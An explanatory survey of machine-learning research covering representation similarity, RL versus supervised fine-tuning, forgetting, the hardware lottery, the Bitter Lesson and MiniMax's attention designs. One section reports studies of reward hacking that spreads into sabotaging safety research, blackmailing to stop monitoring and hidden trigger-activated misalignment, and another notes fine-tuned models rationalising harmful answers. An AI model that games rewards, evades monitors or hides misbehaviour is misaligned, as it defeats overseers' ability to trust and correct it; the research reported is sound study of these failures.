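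Orderly structure may also speed up learning. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the internal activity of a main network, and rewarded the main network both for doing its task and for being easy to compress. On a butterfly image, a main network trained this way by gradient descent formed visibly more regular internal patterns.

They also tried it on a two-layer transformer learning division modulo 97. Such networks often memorise their training examples quickly but take far longer to solve new ones. With the best version of the method, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many steps as with weight decay alone, a standard technique that keeps weights small. These are the median results of eight runs. The saving in compute must be smaller than twelvefold, because each step also runs and updates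 the second network.

So internal structure can affect how much training a capability takes, at least in a toy problem. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote all three studies that favour orderly representations, so independent replications would be valuable. Tests in language models would be valuable too.

### Whether agreement makes models interchangeable

Huh and colleagues found that language models whose neighbours matched those of a strong image model more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This doesn't show that neighbour agreement causes capability, since using larger models and more training data could increase both.

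Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether one language model could use another's representations by training a small network to translate internal states between models. For the three pairs that did not include FLAN-T5, the network picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. For the pair of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, it did no better than chance.

The next step was to insert a translated state into the receiving model while it generated text. When the state was translated from Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini, the output matched the original question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from the wrong question. The two transfers into Mistral-7B had no detectable effect, even though the translations were about as accurate. A model can therefore have a representation that corresponds to another model's without responding to it in the same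 way.

The evidence suggests that capable models trained on broad data increasingly agree about which inputs are alike. This similarity is limited, because two models could group a hundred requests for malicious code together and still respond differently, with one refusing them all and the other complying. A safety detector that reads one model's internal activity would therefore need retesting on every new model, even one that groups inputs similarly.

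## Whether equal scores hide different behaviour

Models with similar representations can still behave differently, so researchers also need to compare behaviour directly. One way is to train copies of one model by different methods until they do equally well on some measure, then compare them on other things. Matching the copies first makes the training method the most likely cause of any other difference, which could otherwise just mean that one copy had learned more.

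Researchers comparing two models can match them on loss, task score, compute or number of training examples, but models matched on one of these usually differ on another. Each training method also tends to use its own kind of data, so an apparent effect of the method could be an effect of the data.

### Equal loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models with nearly the same loss. They trained networks to fill in missing tokens in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. For text from a randomly generated grammar, that minimum was 3.196. An ordinary transformer with 235 million parameters reached 3.204. A second, trained with an extra objective meant to make it less useful for later tasks, reached 3.206.

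They then checked how well a simple classifier could identify a grammatical category from each network's internal activity. It was right 89.9% of the time with the ordinary network and 83.1% with the spoiled one. With a lookup table of the exact probabilities, which has the lowest possible loss, it was right only 71.2% of the time.

Ordinary networks also kept improving on such tests after their loss had stopped falling, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to flatness, which means that small changes to a network's weights hardly raise the loss. They prove, under some assumptions, that the randomness of training on small batches pushes a network towards flatter regions even when the loss can't fall further.

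No developer would want to use the spoiling objective, so that comparison shows only that models with equal loss can still differ. The effect was also clearest close to the minimum loss, which took too much computation to reach on large collections of real text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied models trained on real text and found that those with equal loss on the same data had roughly equal test scores. The two results are compatible if the difference matters mainly near the minimum loss. The largest network in the 2022 experiments had 730 million parameters, so the experiments don't show whether the effect extends to much larger models.

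### What a new skill displaces

Developers can teach an already trained language model a new skill by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers token by token. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares what a model forgets under each method when both teach the new skill equally well.

The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Both methods used the same questions. For mathematics, the example answers came from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, while reinforcement learning used only a right-or-wrong reward. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those that best combined new skill with old abilities. They measured the old abilities with six unrelated tests, including tests of common sense, general knowledge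 and programming.

As the language model improved at the new skill, its scores on the old tests hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply for mathematics. The same pattern appeared in a 7-billion-parameter robot controller that learned to pick up a can and then had to open and close drawers. The language model's internal representations also changed much more under supervised fine-tuning.

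Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves a model's answers from the original ones. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q over possible answers y, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)],

which is zero when p and q are identical.

In their simplest example, a small network is shown a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. Suppose it is shown an even digit and gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "0" 0.2 and "8" 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 on odd digits. Reinforcement learning makes the network's existing correct answers more likely. In the ideal case it keeps their proportions, so the probabilities become 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The divergence of these new probabilities from the old ones is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22, the smallest possible for a network that is always right. Supervised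 fine-tuning might instead use the label "0" for every even digit. The network would still always be right, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

In this toy task, the divergence predicted almost exactly how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothes, whichever training method was used. The best predictor put the original probabilities first in the formula, but the order used here did nearly as well. The relationship was weaker for the language models, where divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

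Further tests suggest that the source of the training answers matters more than the training method. A model that learned only from its own correct answers forgot roughly as little as one that had full reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning also did as well as reinforcement learning when the answers came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. In the toy task, fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence did even better. These results are close to jbetker's claim that the dataset determines the outcome. The methods still differ in practice, because reinforcement learning generates suitable answers during training, while a developer who uses supervised fine-tuning has to find them.

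Other researchers have confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but found weaker support for divergence as the explanation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting in small language models. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was positive on one dataset but often negative on another, though each correlation was calculated from only six models.

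Larger models seem to have the same problem. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised fine-tuning with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and these also lost old abilities as they gained the new skill. They did not repeat the reinforcement learning at those sizes, and they say nobody knows whether the link with divergence holds for the largest models.

However, a developer can avoid much of the forgetting with little extra computation. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone eventually removes the old behaviour completely. If a fraction λ of the examples show the old behaviour, the model retains it with weight λ. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a practical version of this. After ordinary fine-tuning,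 a 14-billion-parameter model did worse on old abilities than an untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model. Mixing in stand-ins for the old training data and penalising divergence from the original model cut forgetting more than sevenfold, without reducing new learning or adding much computation.

### Whether a skill carries over

Two models can also do equally well on the problems they trained on but differ when the rules change. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an 11-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. In one task, it had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, it had to follow route instructions through a city, using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

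The researchers gave all models the same short period of supervised fine-tuning, then continued with one method or the other, using equal compute. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
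| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

A score of 1.3% is far lower than guessing among the few available moves would produce. The model had probably learned to give compass directions regardless of the instructions.

Equal compute did not guarantee equal performance, though. When the cards were images, supervised fine-tuning never matched reinforcement learning even under the original rule, despite ten more attempts with other settings. The fine-tuned model may therefore have done poorly under the new rule because it never learned the task at all. Reinforcement learning also made no progress without the initial fine-tuning, which taught the model to answer in a usable format.

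Reinforcement learning also uses more compute per training token, because the model has to generate its own attempts. Chu and colleagues estimate that the model generated about six tokens for each training token in the card game. At 2N FLOP per generated token, this adds 12N to the usual 6N for training. The total of 18N is about three times the compute per training token of supervised fine-tuning.

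Two later studies suggest that comparisons like this used too little training or too little data for supervised fine-tuning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved in other subjects too. Its score on a graduate-level science test, for instance, rose from 44.1% before training to 63.3%. Smaller models gained less from the same data, and much more aggressive training eventually made the large model worse.

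Ren and colleagues show that skills can carry over after supervised fine-tuning. They did not train a model by reinforcement learning for comparison, so their results don't show whether skills carry over equally well after both methods. They also found that safety got worse as reasoning improved, which a developer who looked only at the reasoning scores would miss. The trained models sometimes answered harmful requests after reasoning that, for example, the purpose was educational. This happened much less when the training solutions left out the long reasoning.

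Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while supervised fine-tuning at first used one correct answer per problem from a larger model. The two trained models scored 74.8% and 75.0% on a standard mathematics test. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7% and the fine-tuned model scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score higher than 1.1% on these multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the fine-tuned model often failed to answer in a form the marking program could read.

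The average gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on general reasoning closed when Hou and colleagues used as many answers for the first as for the second. This increased the fine-tuning data from about 15,600 answers to 138,000, most of them wrong. The wrong answers may have helped because they still contained useful steps. The larger collections also included rarer ways of solving problems, which the model went on to use in other subjects.

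With the best mixture of data, supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning. But 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the developer would have to run both kinds of training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) notes that supervised fine-tuning typically needs less compute, but this saves compute only if good answers are already available.

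### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that models which learned to do this in programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training prompt described the hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

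Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. In some runs, they added a sentence to the prompt, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They then tested the models in unrelated situations, including ones where a model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

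In these tests, models that learned to hack with the added sentence misbehaved about as little as models that had never hacked, while those that learned to hack without it misbehaved much more. The model, the problems and the learned skill were the same, so this comparison isolates one detail of the training method unusually well.

Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that the added sentence leaves training with less to change. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper on the technique, sketch a mathematical model of this. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of attempts under the ordinary prompt and 80% when the prompt allows it. Training it to cheat every time under the ordinary prompt raises its usual rate by 90 percentage points. Training it to cheat every time with permission raises its rate with permission by 20 points. If half of that increase carries over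 to the ordinary prompt, the usual rate rises by 10 points.

The effect of permission also depends on how the model receives it. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. It then described hacking more favourably, but after learning to hack it misbehaved more than models that had received no permission. The model's stated opinion of hacking therefore predicted poorly how learning to hack would change its behaviour.

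The benefit of inoculation is uncertain. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026), who also built an open version of the experiment, found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny's result does not explain the disagreement, because they trained only one model, briefly, on one kind of task.

Inoculation may also hide misbehaviour instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach models bad behaviour, including writing insecure code, and tried several ways to stop it spreading. The models often passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. After inoculation, a prompt similar in form to the one used in training could trigger the misbehaviour even if it meant the opposite.

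Diluting the bad data had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a programming format. In a separate experiment, models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples still misbehaved in response to such cues.

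These experiments did not use reinforcement learning. When Dubiński and colleagues made supervised fine-tuning more like reinforcement learning, by using the model's own answers or by including reasoning, inoculated models still misbehaved in response to cues, but less often.

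## How hardware and price selected today's designs

The training method can change how a model behaves even when its scores stay the same, so it matters why developers choose particular methods and designs. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, and that the winning idea need not be better than its rivals.

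### Ideas that came too early

Hooker's earliest example is the analytical engine, which Charles Babbage designed in 1837. In principle, users could have programmed it to perform any computation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered the stored program and conditional branching about a century later, when electronic components let them build working machines.

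Hooker's main example is the neural network. By 1989, researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, and most of the other algorithms for deep learning already existed. But deep networks did not become widely accepted until the 2010s. Hooker mostly blames the general-purpose processor, or CPU, which handles complicated instructions well but runs them largely one at a time. A deep network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications, and a CPU has to fetch the numbers for them from memory through a narrow channel. Some companies and laboratories built specialised machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but many of these suited logic programming better than neural networks, and sales were too low to pay for further development.

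Graphics processing units (GPUs) solved the problem by accident. Engineers designed them for graphics, which requires the same simple operations on many numbers at once, and the video game market paid for their development. In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on them. Hooker cites a 2012 Google paper in which researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. These counts exaggerate the difference in raw arithmetic, because each GPU contains hundreds of small arithmetic units, but the second team still needed far less equipment.

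Hardware may not explain the whole delay. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point out that a lack of suitable software and data also held back deep learning.

Programmable computers and neural networks both eventually succeeded, so in these cases the hardware lottery delayed the result by decades but did not change it. These examples may be biased, though, because if an idea never got suitable hardware, historians have no later success from which to learn what the world missed.

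Capsule networks might be an idea of this kind. Their inventors wanted to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks, such as trouble with rotated objects. A capsule network groups its units and repeatedly adjusts how strongly each group feeds the next. Citing a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, Hooker reports that these operations run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs (Google's specialised AI chips). This makes capsule networks expensive to test at scale. It does not show that they would have beaten convolutional networks on better-suited chips, and Hooker does not claim that they would.

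### Why transformers fit the chips

A transformer processes a whole training text at once, while a recurrent network goes token by token, and this affects how much work a chip can do with each weight it fetches. Suppose that a training text has T tokens and that the network represents each one by d numbers. A transformer layer stacks the tokens into a matrix X, with T rows and d columns, and multiplies it by a d-by-d matrix of weights W:

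Y = XW.

This takes 2Td² FLOP, but the chip needs to fetch each of the d² weights only once and uses it in 2T operations. For a text of 2,048 tokens, that is 4,096 operations per weight. Attention combines information from different tokens through additional matrix products.

A simple recurrent network calculates its state h at step t from the state before it and the new token x:

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t).

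The chip can compute every U x_t in advance, but it must compute W h_(t−1) one step at a time, for 2,048 steps. Each step multiplies W by a single list of numbers, so the chip does only two operations for each weight it fetches. Training on 64 texts at once raises this to 128 operations per weight, but the chip must still take the 2,048 steps in order. A transformer training on the same 64 texts does about 262,000 operations per weight.

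The transformer turned training into the operation that GPUs already did best. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) write in *Should attention be all we need?* that the transformer's designers wanted to improve machine translation and took no inspiration from biology. By 2022 transformers also led the main benchmarks in image classification, object detection and speech recognition.

### How a lead becomes lock-in

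A design that suits today's chips influences which chips engineers build next. Hooker and Fishman and Hancox-Li describe different parts of the resulting cycle:

1. Chip makers optimise for the leading design. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30–80 million over two to three years, and says that it pays only if people will use the chip for more than three years. Nobody can promise that for an untested design.
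2. Programmers add fast routines for the leading design to shared software libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow.
3. Researchers learn from practice how to get the design to work well, and have no such intuition for its rivals.
4. The field rewards record scores on standard benchmarks, so a newcomer has to beat a design that many people have already tuned.
5. Few researchers try alternatives, which leaves little evidence in their favour, and the next round of investment goes to the same design.

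One of two equally good designs can become much cheaper because people happened to use it first. Suppose that a project costs 100 units with either design, and that each project makes the next one with the same design 5% cheaper. If the first twenty projects use design A, the next will cost 36 units with A and still 100 with B. A sensible researcher will choose A, even though B would have been just as cheap after twenty projects. Klinger and colleagues give a real example from nuclear power, where early military demand favoured the light-water reactor, and civilian power stations were then built with the same design even though it suited them less well.

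Researchers have measured the software step most directly. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested how well three popular libraries worked on GPUs and TPUs. They ranked each library's functions by use in a large collection of public code, then selected the top 20 plus five random functions from each tenth of the ranking. After exclusions, they had 63 to 65 functions per library, which they ran on both kinds of chip using the library's own tests.

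| Library | Functions failing at least one test on a GPU | On a TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

The most used PyTorch functions were no more reliable on a TPU than the rest. All 43 PyTorch functions that the researchers could time on both a GPU and a TPU were slower on the TPU, and 81% were more than ten times slower. Sorting a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU. A two-dimensional convolution, which chips can carry out as a matrix product, took only about one and a half times as long on the TPU.

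Mince and colleagues warn that their tests are much shorter than real training runs. Moving data to the TPU and preparing the program for it can take up much of a short test, so the slowdowns probably overstate what a developer would face in training. The software versions are also several years old. The study, which Hooker co-wrote, concludes that poor portability holds back innovation, but it measured only portability.

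JAX, however, hardly ever failed on either chip. Google's programmers designed it with TPUs in mind, and 92% of the functions timed were faster on the TPU. Much of the difficulty of moving between chips therefore comes from missing engineering work, which someone could pay for. Engineers do that work for established designs. In 2020, for example, Hooker noted that chips could not take advantage of unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights scattered through a network, but that engineers were already working on the problem because pruning helps the networks that companies use.

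*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) extends the idea to software that AI agents write. It describes a "software engineering lottery", in which an organisation's existing skills, tools, specifications and tests affect which kinds of agent succeed there. A company that builds its working methods around one provider's model may find it hard to switch, even if it owns all the code. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. The same agents could also weaken lock-in, since they might cheaply write the missing routines for an unusual chip.

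### Whether research has narrowed

If lock-in is strong, research should become less varied. Klinger and colleagues looked for this in 1.84 million preprints that researchers had posted by August 2020. They picked out the papers on AI, used a statistical model to find over 500 topics in the abstracts, and calculated how diverse the topics were each year. One of their measures, the Rao–Stirling index, is

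D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ,

summed over all ordered pairs of different topics. Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. Two topics with equal shares and a distance of 1 give D = 0.5. If one of them grows to 90%, D falls to 0.18. If the shares stay equal but the distance is only 0.2, D is 0.1.

Diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017, both on this index and on a simpler one that ignores distance. A third measure, which ignores how popular each topic is, levelled off at a different time. Some checks with other methods showed a decline in the final years, but the main finding is that diversity stopped growing, a weaker claim than the "narrowing" in the title.

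The measure's topics also include applications, such as medical scans and pandemics, so a field that used one architecture for more purposes could appear more diverse. This may be why measured diversity rose between 2012 and 2017, while deep learning was displacing other methods. The data end in 2020, before the boom in chatbots.

Companies' papers covered a narrower range of topics than everyone else's. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly sampled 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and the company samples were less diverse on every measure. Papers with company authors also received 26 citations on average, compared with 14 for the rest. They still had about twice as many after the researchers adjusted for the year, the number of institutions and the topics. But a few universities with close ties to industry, including MIT and Stanford, had some of the narrowest ranges of topics.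 The study is descriptive and does not show that companies caused others to work on fewer topics.

Unequal access to computing power is one way hardware and price might have selected today's designs. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, called this inequality the "compute divide". They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and elite universities had participated more in the main AI conferences since 2012, while other universities fell behind.

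*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models, meaning ones that were highly cited, historically important or the best of their time. It defines a large-scale model as one in the top quarter for training compute among models of the same period. Academic laboratories built about 65% of large-scale models in the early 2010s but about 10% in the early 2020s, and industry-only teams built 81% in 2022. In a separate sample of 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading conference, teams with industry members used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams.

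Part of this gap exists because academic research is more varied and often needs less compute, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. But many academics now study models that companies have released. The number of NeurIPS papers on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. This work adds to knowledge of the dominant design but does little to advance its rivals.

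The groups with the most reason to explore unusual designs are therefore the least able to train them at scale. This fits the lock-in account, but it would also happen if transformers were the best design and companies had recognised this first.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the better methods won out in the history of AI. He holds that researchers keep building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which helps at first, but that progress then slows and these programs are overtaken by a general method that can use more computation. He concludes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation".

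In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, statistical methods for speech recognition beat methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical methods. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

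The explanation is the falling price of computation. During a research project of a few years, a researcher has roughly fixed computing power, so the obvious way to improve results is to add human knowledge. Over a longer period, computation becomes vastly cheaper, and methods that can use more of it keep improving while the others stall. Sutton identifies these methods as search and learning.

He selected his cases and doesn't count failures. Many general methods that could in principle use more computation must have failed too. Cheaper chips account for only part of the growth in computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues put the doubling time for training compute at six months since the early 2010s, against about two years for Moore's law, the trend in the number of transistors on a chip. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies compute by about a million and the second by 32. The rest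 had to come from more specialised chips, bigger clusters and longer training runs, and companies pay for these only when they already believe in a method.

The price of computation also depends on the operation. GPUs and TPUs made matrix products much cheaper, but they reduced the price of a capsule network's operations far less. A method can take advantage of cheaper computation only if it uses the operations that have become cheaper, so Sutton's argument partly depends on Hooker's.

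### Telling the accounts apart

Much of the history fits both Hooker's account and Sutton's. Neural networks succeeded once GPUs made them cheap to train. Hooker can attribute that success to the arrival of the right hardware, and Sutton to the method's ability to use more computation. Chess is also ambiguous, because Sutton himself says the winning program used special hardware, and Fishman and Hancox-Li cite the field's over-specialisation in chess as a case of path dependence.

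The accounts also explain different choices. Sutton compares learning with hand-built knowledge, not one learning method with another, so the Bitter Lesson does little to explain why transformers beat recurrent networks. Hooker's account explains that better, but it is weaker on the fall of symbolic AI, which represented knowledge as logical rules. By her own account, symbolic AI had better tools for decades, including popular programming languages and even specialised machines that suited it, yet it lost its dominance. A strong theory of lock-in has to explain that loss, and the most likely explanation is that the video game industry had paid to develop a chip that turned out to be better for symbolic AI's rival, neural networks.

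Counting FLOP can help where the accounts make different predictions, because a FLOP count doesn't depend on how fast a network runs on a particular chip. If the transformer's only advantage were its fit with GPUs, a recurrent network should perform equally well with the same FLOP. The LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues trained performed worse, and the gap grew as compute increased, which suggests that the transformer was a better method as well as a better fit for GPUs. But xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, kept up with transformers in much larger experiments, so researchers may have given up on recurrent networks too early.

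Fishman and Hancox-Li cite two cases in which a fairer comparison changed the result. In image recognition, transformers had overtaken convolutional networks, but the older networks became competitive again on large datasets when researchers gave them some of the newer engineering improvements. Uneven effort can explain why convolutional networks fell behind, but hardware can't, because they run well on GPUs. In metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together, a decade of apparent progress nearly vanished once researchers allowed for the extra compute that the newer methods had used. The extra compute did improve the results, as Sutton would expect, but the methods themselves were hardly better than the older ones.

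Ideas can also be neglected for reasons other than hardware. Spiking networks, whose units send signals only when their input changes, have been around since the 1990s, and Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute their lack of success largely to standard chips. But they also describe a feature of biological neurons that has not caught on, even though programmers could often add it to an ordinary network by changing one line of code.

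A proper test would be to tune a neglected design as much as the transformer has been tuned, then train both at several scales and record FLOP, time and money. If the neglected design fell steadily further behind per FLOP, it would be a worse method at those scales. If it kept up per FLOP but took far longer or cost far more to train, the chips would be the cause of its disadvantage. If it kept up on all three measures, researchers probably neglected it out of habit. Part of this test is already possible for spiking networks, because chips that suit them exist. If spiking networks still do worse on those chips after serious tuning, the hardware lottery will no longer be a good explanation for their failure.

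## Recent design decisions under a compute budget

Full attention runs well on today's chips, but its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000,000 tokens is 125 times as long as one of 8,000. Comparing each token with every earlier one then takes about 15,600 times as many comparisons (125²), or 500 billion instead of 32 million. Each layer does this many times over, in parallel copies of the operation called heads. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, put the arithmetic for one layer at

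2HdN² FLOP,

where N is the length of the text, H is the number of heads and d is how many numbers each head uses per token.

The computation in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the text's length. In a standard transformer 6,144 numbers wide, full attention adds about 11% to the other arithmetic at 8,000 tokens, but at a million tokens it takes more than 13 times as much arithmetic as everything else. Replacing it in seven of every eight layers with something that needs almost no computation would therefore cut the total by less than a tenth at 8,000 tokens and by about four fifths at a million. A design that needs much less computation in theory may save little on the texts that most people send.

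### MiniMax's hybrid

The Chinese developer MiniMax has changed its mind about this cost twice and published its reasons.

| Model | Released | Attention | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Full in one layer of eight, linear in the rest | 456 billion | 45.9 billion |
| M2 | October 2025 | Full in every layer | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion |
| M3 | Mid-2026 | Sparse | About 428 billion | About 23 billion |

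Linear attention saves work by changing the order of a multiplication. In full attention, each token has a query (what it is looking for), a key (what it can be found by) and a value (what it contributes). The network multiplies all the queries Q by all the keys K, which gives a table with N rows and N columns, and uses the table to mix the values V. It also rescales each row so that the weights add up to 1. Without that rescaling, the network can multiply the keys and values first:

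(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV).

KᵀV is a d × d matrix, however long the text is. With d = 128 for each head, it holds 16,384 numbers, which the network updates at each token. It is a fixed-size memory, like a recurrent network's state, and a long text may contain more information than it can hold.

*MiniMax-01* (2025), the company's report on the first model, describes tests on networks of up to 7 billion parameters. Purely linear networks did about as well as transformers on most tasks but were poor at finding a fact hidden in a long text. Restoring full attention in every eighth layer fixed this. In a larger comparison with 28 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, the hybrid beat full attention on six of eight tests. MiniMax concluded that the hybrid was better at retrieval and needed less compute. The fitted loss curves gave a slight reason for caution, because full attention had the higher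 exponent (0.0798 against 0.0763), so the hybrid's advantage shrank as compute grew.

The saving mattered more for reasoning models, because their chains of thought can be very long. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a reasoning model built on MiniMax-01. At 100,000 generated tokens, the model needed about 25% of the FLOP of DeepSeek R1, which uses full attention. On short answers it would have needed more than R1, because it uses 45.9 billion parameters per token and R1 uses 37 billion.

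MiniMax trained M1 by reinforcement learning on 512 chips in three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700, or about $2 per chip-hour. At first the rewards did not rise, because the software that generated answers and the software that learned from them rounded numbers differently. The engineers corrected this mismatch, which they could not have predicted from a FLOP count.

### The return to full attention

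MiniMax dropped the hybrid nine months after releasing it. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, the head of pre-training, starts from the premise that developers want efficient attention only because compute is limited. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, which is short by current standards. Sun gives reasons why MiniMax chose full attention anyway.

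One was the quality of the hybrid, which had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time but at a larger scale was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. The engineers devised a substitute test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. They did not know whether this would carry over to real tasks at a still larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Finding out is difficult because harder tasks need far more computation before a difference stands out from chance. Sun notes the irony that this research needs so much compute when researchers study efficient attention because they are short of it.

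The other obstacle was software. Many linear designs are limited by memory access, even in training, so chips do much less arithmetic than they could. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding, which makes it harder to save memory by storing numbers at low precision. Two standard ways of reducing the cost of serving models did not yet support linear attention either. One keeps the work already done on the start of a conversation and reuses it for the next message. The other drafts several tokens using little compute and has the full model check them all at once. Sun thought all these problems could be solved.

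*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the later technical report, gives figures for another alternative to full attention, a hybrid of full-attention and sliding-window layers. In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to earlier tokens within a fixed distance. MiniMax trained the hybrid and compared it with a model that used full attention in every layer.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
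|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A developer who tested only general knowledge and texts of 32,000 tokens would have seen no reason to spend the extra compute on full attention. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, the independent writer Sebastian Raschka considers the results more mixed than a clear win for full attention, and he points out that the software obstacles come from particular implementations, not from efficient attention itself.

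The comparison also put sliding-window attention at a disadvantage, because MiniMax converted a model that had already been trained with full attention. According to Sun, networks develop their patterns for retrieving information across a whole text early in training, and later training hardly changes them. A model trained with sliding windows from the beginning might have done better. The table also has no results for linear attention, which is the method MiniMax dropped for M2.

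MiniMax saved compute elsewhere. M2 uses about a fifth as many parameters per token as MiniMax-01, which makes it cheaper on short texts whatever its attention costs. To generate one token after n earlier ones, attention takes about 4HdLn FLOP, where L is the number of layers that use it in full. If M2's heads use 128 numbers each, as MiniMax-01's do, the totals per token are roughly

- MiniMax-01: 92 billion + 0.33 million × n
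- M2: 20 billion + 1.5 million × n.

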